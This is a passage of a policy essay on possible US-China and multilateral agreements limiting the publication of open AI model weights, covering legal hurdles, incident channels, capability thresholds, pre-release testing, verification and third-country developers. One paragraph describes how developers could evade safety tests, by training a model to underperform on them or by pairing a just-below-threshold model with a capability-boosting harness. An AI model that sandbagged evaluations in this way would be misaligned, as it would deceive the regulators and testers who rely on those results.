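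A ban on downloading foreign models would raise another difficulty, because Americans have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned the magazine *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. To restrict Kimi K3, the government would have to persuade judges that it was controlling a dangerous tool rather than an unwelcome publication, and it would need evidence of what the model can do. Controls on chips avoid this problem because shipping chips is not plausibly speech.

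## What agreements between states can change

Unlike an American regulator, the Chinese government can stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing a model, and it might do so if the United States gave something in return. An agreement between the two governments could therefore lengthen the lag, L, more than most national measures could. As of early December 2026, they have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but not to limit the publication of weights.

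### What existed by December 2026

The current talks date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On May 19, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The seventh item in the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Judging by the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly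 the same wording on AI but calls it "super intelligence". Neither government's item on AI mentions open weights.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear at the time which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a narrow, voluntary channel for technical information about malfunctions, theft, loss of control and misuse by non-state groups. Under that plan, China could warn the United States that someone had stolen a model's weights, but it would not have to give notice before a Chinese company published a model.

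The dialogue is more relevant to the subject. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it quotes no promise about weights and mentions no session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a firmer result, which the Chinese account doesn't confirm.

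Other governments have gone a little further on paper. Nine of them, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the Paris Call on November 9 with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has one clause on open weights, in which developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Developers also promise ways to shut down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The complaint is fair on open weights, because the declaration sets no capability level above which a company must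 keep its weights private.

Britain wants a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced Andy Burnham's November 30 call for nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The proposed agreement, called the Manchester Compact, would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The checks could limit publication if models that failed them had to stay private, but Britain has not proposed that.

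| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, with no public rules for its use | None |
| US-China AI dialogue | A round was due in November | None yet, though testing before release is on the agenda |
| Paris Call | Signed, without the United States or China | Acknowledges a risk but sets no limit |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | None announced |

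An agreement that did affect publication could take at least four forms.

### A shared threshold

The two governments could each forbid their developers to publish the weights of any model above an agreed level of ability in a named field, such as writing exploits or planning a biological attack. Developers could still sell supervised access to such models.

The United States would gain time, because its developers' restraint would work for as long as the agreement held. China would gain protection from attackers who use open models, and a promise that American companies would not take its foreign users by publishing stronger ones. In the earlier example from Beijing's side, the value of closing China's best models would rise from −72 to +72 if the United States reliably promised not to publish an equal American model for two years, instead of one appearing after six months.

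The table applies the original worked example, in which a comparable model would otherwise become public after one month.

| What happens | Months until publication | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | −15 |
| One side breaks the agreement after six months | 6 | +30 |
| A developer in another country publishes after a year | 12 | +84 |
| The agreement lasts two years | 24 | +192 |

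With these invented figures, even a temporary agreement is therefore useful if it delays publication beyond the break-even point of 2.7 months.

Choosing the threshold would be harder. Both governments have already used 10²⁶ training operations as a limit, so that number would be easy to agree on. But it is a poor measure of danger, since Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through post-training alone. A threshold based on tests in each field would be better.

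In their Institute for Progress report reviewing the pacing letter, Fist and Khan propose setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance and acting only if a model or activity crosses them. This approach is also useful for open weights. People who expect no danger can accept the rule because they don't think it will apply. Chinese officials who doubt that open models will help anyone make a pandemic virus could, for the same reason, agree to keep private any model that would.

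A developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on the tests and relying on outsiders to restore the ability after publication. It could also publish a model just below the threshold, with software, known as a harness, that makes the model more capable. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster places much of the danger in the harness. Testers would have to retrain each model and give it good tools before measuring it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

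### Common tests before release

A less demanding agreement would require developers in both countries to put their models through the same tests before publishing them, without deciding in advance what happens if a model does badly. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests a working group to explore a similar Chinese idea for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

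The United States would learn what a Chinese open model can do before attackers have it. China would get evidence that American companies follow the same rules, which its state broadcaster CCTV demanded before the September talks. Chinese developers could also gain customers if Washington promised not to ban or discourage the use of models that passed, which would give Moonshot and Z.ai a commercial reason to take part.

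Open weights make it easy to catch a developer who submits a safe version of a model for testing and publishes another. Testers can record a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the tested files, and compare it with the hash of the published ones. Any change to the weights would almost certainly produce a different hash. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a hosted model, because they never receive the files.

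The tests themselves are more sensitive. A good test of exploit writing may contain unpatched software flaws, and a good test of biological weapons contains knowledge that governments want to keep from each other. Each country could instead use its own secret questions to test an agreed list of skills, and share only the scores. Those scores would be harder to compare and easier to falsify, although each side could check the other's scores once the weights were public.

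It is also unclear who would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from CAISI to the State Department, and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or the diplomacy. It describes similarly divided authority in China.

Tests alone do not change L in the formula if a developer can publish the model regardless of the results, but they improve everyone's estimates of h and s. They could also make each government more confident that the other will hold back, which an assurance game requires.

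### Notice and a delay for defenders

A third kind of agreement would let each country's developers keep publishing even very capable models, but only after telling both governments and giving defenders access for a fixed period. Parts of this process already exist in Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 and the advance notice in China's draft export rules.

China would give up much less than under a threshold, since its companies would keep their foreign users and the publicity they get from publishing. The United States would get time to repair software. Both would benefit from repairs to programs they both use, such as Linux.

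The length of the delay matters a good deal. By Commey's formula, with standard rates for attackers and defenders, a two-week head start gives a defender about a 9% chance of putting the model to use before the attacker has a substitute and before the general release. The chance rises to roughly 40% with three months and a little under 60% with six. In the main worked example, three extra months were also enough to make restraint worthwhile, even without counting any lasting benefit from the repairs.

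The easiest way to cheat would be to follow the rule but misuse the access it grants. An intelligence service that receives an unreleased model could look for flaws in the other country's systems without reporting them. Limiting access to software maintainers and security companies would reduce this danger, but either government could pressure its own companies. A developer might also give foreign defenders a slower or weaker version during the delay. The defenders would discover this only after publication, too late to recover the lost weeks.

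This design suits software much better than biology, where defences take years to put in place.

### Parallel export controls

The two governments might also coordinate without signing anything. Each would restrict the export of its most dangerous models for its own stated reasons, and continue as long as the other did the same.

Such controls have political advantages. Neither president would have to trust the other publicly, accept inspectors or admit to a concession. China would be protecting technology and cybersecurity, and the United States would be denying weapons to its enemies. Either could start with a narrow rule and widen it if the other followed.

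The American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and so does the Chinese draft. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese legal scholars have noticed that American law does nothing to stop published weights from spreading. For tacit coordination to change L, both governments would have to remove the exemption for the same dangerous models. Several Chinese scholars, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI, have proposed tiers that would remove it for such models. A US court might strike down an American rule of this kind as a limit on speech, leaving only China bound.

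Cheating could look like ordinary administration, such as a ministry granting a licence it should have refused or deciding that a model falls just outside a category. China-US Focus warned during earlier talks that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. Unwritten rules are also easy to misread, since each side has to guess what the other considers a breach.

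### Detecting a breach

Most proposals to limit AI are difficult to verify because training is hard to observe. A government could train a forbidden model in a data centre that foreigners never visit. To prepare for agreements to limit AI, IFP recommends an American consortium on verification technology, test hardware, prizes, a data centre whose work outsiders can check, and intelligence agency monitoring of foreign computing.

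A promise not to publish weights needs almost no verification measures. Publication is meant to reach as many people as possible, so the other side would learn of a breach within hours and could download and test the model itself.

Quick detection makes cooperation easier to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both publish, and 4 if it publishes alone. Suppose the two countries face this choice with every new generation of models, and each holds back until the other publishes. A side that publishes gains 1 once, then loses 1 in every later round. If δ is the chance that the game continues for another round, holding back is at least as good when:

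3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

This is true when δ is at least 0.5. If a breach stayed hidden for one extra round, the cheater would gain twice before the other side responded, and δ would have to be at least 0.71. So an agreement on publication can survive in a less stable relationship than an agreement on secret training.

But published weights can't be recalled, even if the violation is detected. The other side can retaliate by publishing its own model, which may punish the cheater but adds to the danger for everyone. The calculation also assumes that each round does limited damage. If one published model could help someone start a pandemic, the threat to publish in the next round would be of little use.

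It may also be hard to establish who published a model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called Miqu. The French developer Mistral later confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. A government that wanted to break an agreement quietly could stage a similar leak, allow the weights to be stolen, or have a company in another country publish a model distilled from the one it had agreed not to release.

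The agreement could hold each state responsible for any release of its developers' weights, whatever the cause. That would give both states a strong reason to improve security, but it would also allow a hostile third party to wreck the agreement by stealing a model and uploading it. A more workable rule might require the state to report a theft immediately through the incident channel, help remove copies from large websites, and show how the thief got in. Repeated accidents would count against that state.

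### Developers in other countries

As in the weakest-link structure, one capable developer outside the agreement can release a comparable model. The strongest open models currently come from China and the United States, but other countries have developers too, including Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana in Japan. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models. Epoch AI's figures imply that countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, which is more than China's share but is spread across many countries.

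An agreement between two powers could still be useful. In the earlier example, stopping three of the five capable developers would lengthen the average wait for the first publication from 2.4 to six months. The wait might be longer in practice, because developers that build on Qwen would have no newer Chinese model to start from. But Chinese or American researchers who wanted to publish might move abroad, as the company Manus moved to Singapore.

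Many governments would object to such an agreement because they rely on open weights to avoid depending on a foreign company. Their fear of being cut off is reasonable after the sudden loss of Claude Fable 5 in June. Chinese open models have become the main alternative, and Hall cites Mozilla's finding that they made up seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks what the alternative to open models would be and questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. People in Brazil or Kenya could also object that those companies would all be in two countries.

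The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Most countries eventually joined, but India refused to accept a permanent division between states allowed the weapons and states forbidden them. It stayed out of the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

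A treaty on weights would need a similar bargain. The two powers could keep supplying good open models below the threshold, which would satisfy most users. They could guarantee hosted access to stronger models, or install copies in secure data centres abroad that the supplier could not switch off. They could give other countries' defenders early access and a say in setting the threshold. The United States could also make sales of advanced chips conditional on joining the treaty, though this would confirm the suspicion that the rules serve the powerful.

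The Paris Call may matter more for these countries than for the two powers. France, Canada and Japan signed it, as did Mistral and Cohere, so it includes several of the most likely publishers outside the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore, South Korea and India did not sign. South Korea and India belong to the G20, so Britain's proposal could reach them.

### Whether the two governments would agree

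The best reason to expect an agreement is that some attacks would harm both countries. A pathogen released in one, for example, would soon reach the other. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at a Beijing university, warns that AI could give small groups or individuals biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory, and points out that neither country benefits from this.

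The Center for American Progress argues that the United States and China don't have to trust each other if both understand the danger. It says the Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten that. Beijing may worry less about its own laboratories, which it believes it can control, than about an American company releasing a model too hastily. This gives China a reason to want rules for American developers, though the argument is more about loss of control than open weights.

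The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line for AI;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat";
- a regular working group on pacing;
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public;
- a statement by the two presidents.

The visit produced the first and, with the dialogue, perhaps part of the third. The definition would have been the most useful for an agreement on weights, because CCTV had asked for a distinction between real threats and mere technological competition. China suspects that American safety rules are meant to hold back Chinese companies. A narrow definition that covered biological weapons and attacks on hospitals, but not programming skill, would partly address that suspicion.

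CCTV's demand that rules apply equally to American companies is already partly met. The Center for American Progress notes that the US government's unpublished testing framework exempts Chinese open models, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. It also cites an Illinois law that will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. But Chinese officials can't inspect the unpublished framework, and a state law gives them little assurance about national policy.

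The dispute over chips is the largest obstacle. The Commerce Department tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that chips and export controls remained unresolved, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new curbs would test the détente. American advocates of an agreement disagree about how to handle the dispute. IFP wants stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage, along with a dialogue to develop common guidelines and prepare verification. Amodei's three-step plan also combines talks with firm export controls. The Center for American Progress would keep chips and distillation from taking over the AI talks.

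The United States can use its leverage only if it is willing to trade some of it. If it asks Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models and also denies them the chips they need to sell access to those models instead, they have little reason to accept. Letting them rent more chips, under supervision, to serve customers would be a natural concession, but it would also help them train stronger models unless inspectors could distinguish serving from training.

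Neither president has shown much interest in binding rules. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and Trump was reluctant that month to add guardrails that might endanger American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Tsinghua CISS fears that strategic competition will overshadow the dialogue, and notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for it.

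These obstacles hinder a general threshold more than a narrow promise. A promise to give advance notice of models that are unusually good at hacking would let China keep publishing and require no concession on chips. A ban on publishing models that substantially help someone make a pandemic virus would also be relatively easy to accept, since hardly any customers need that ability and a company can remove it and still publish the rest of the model.
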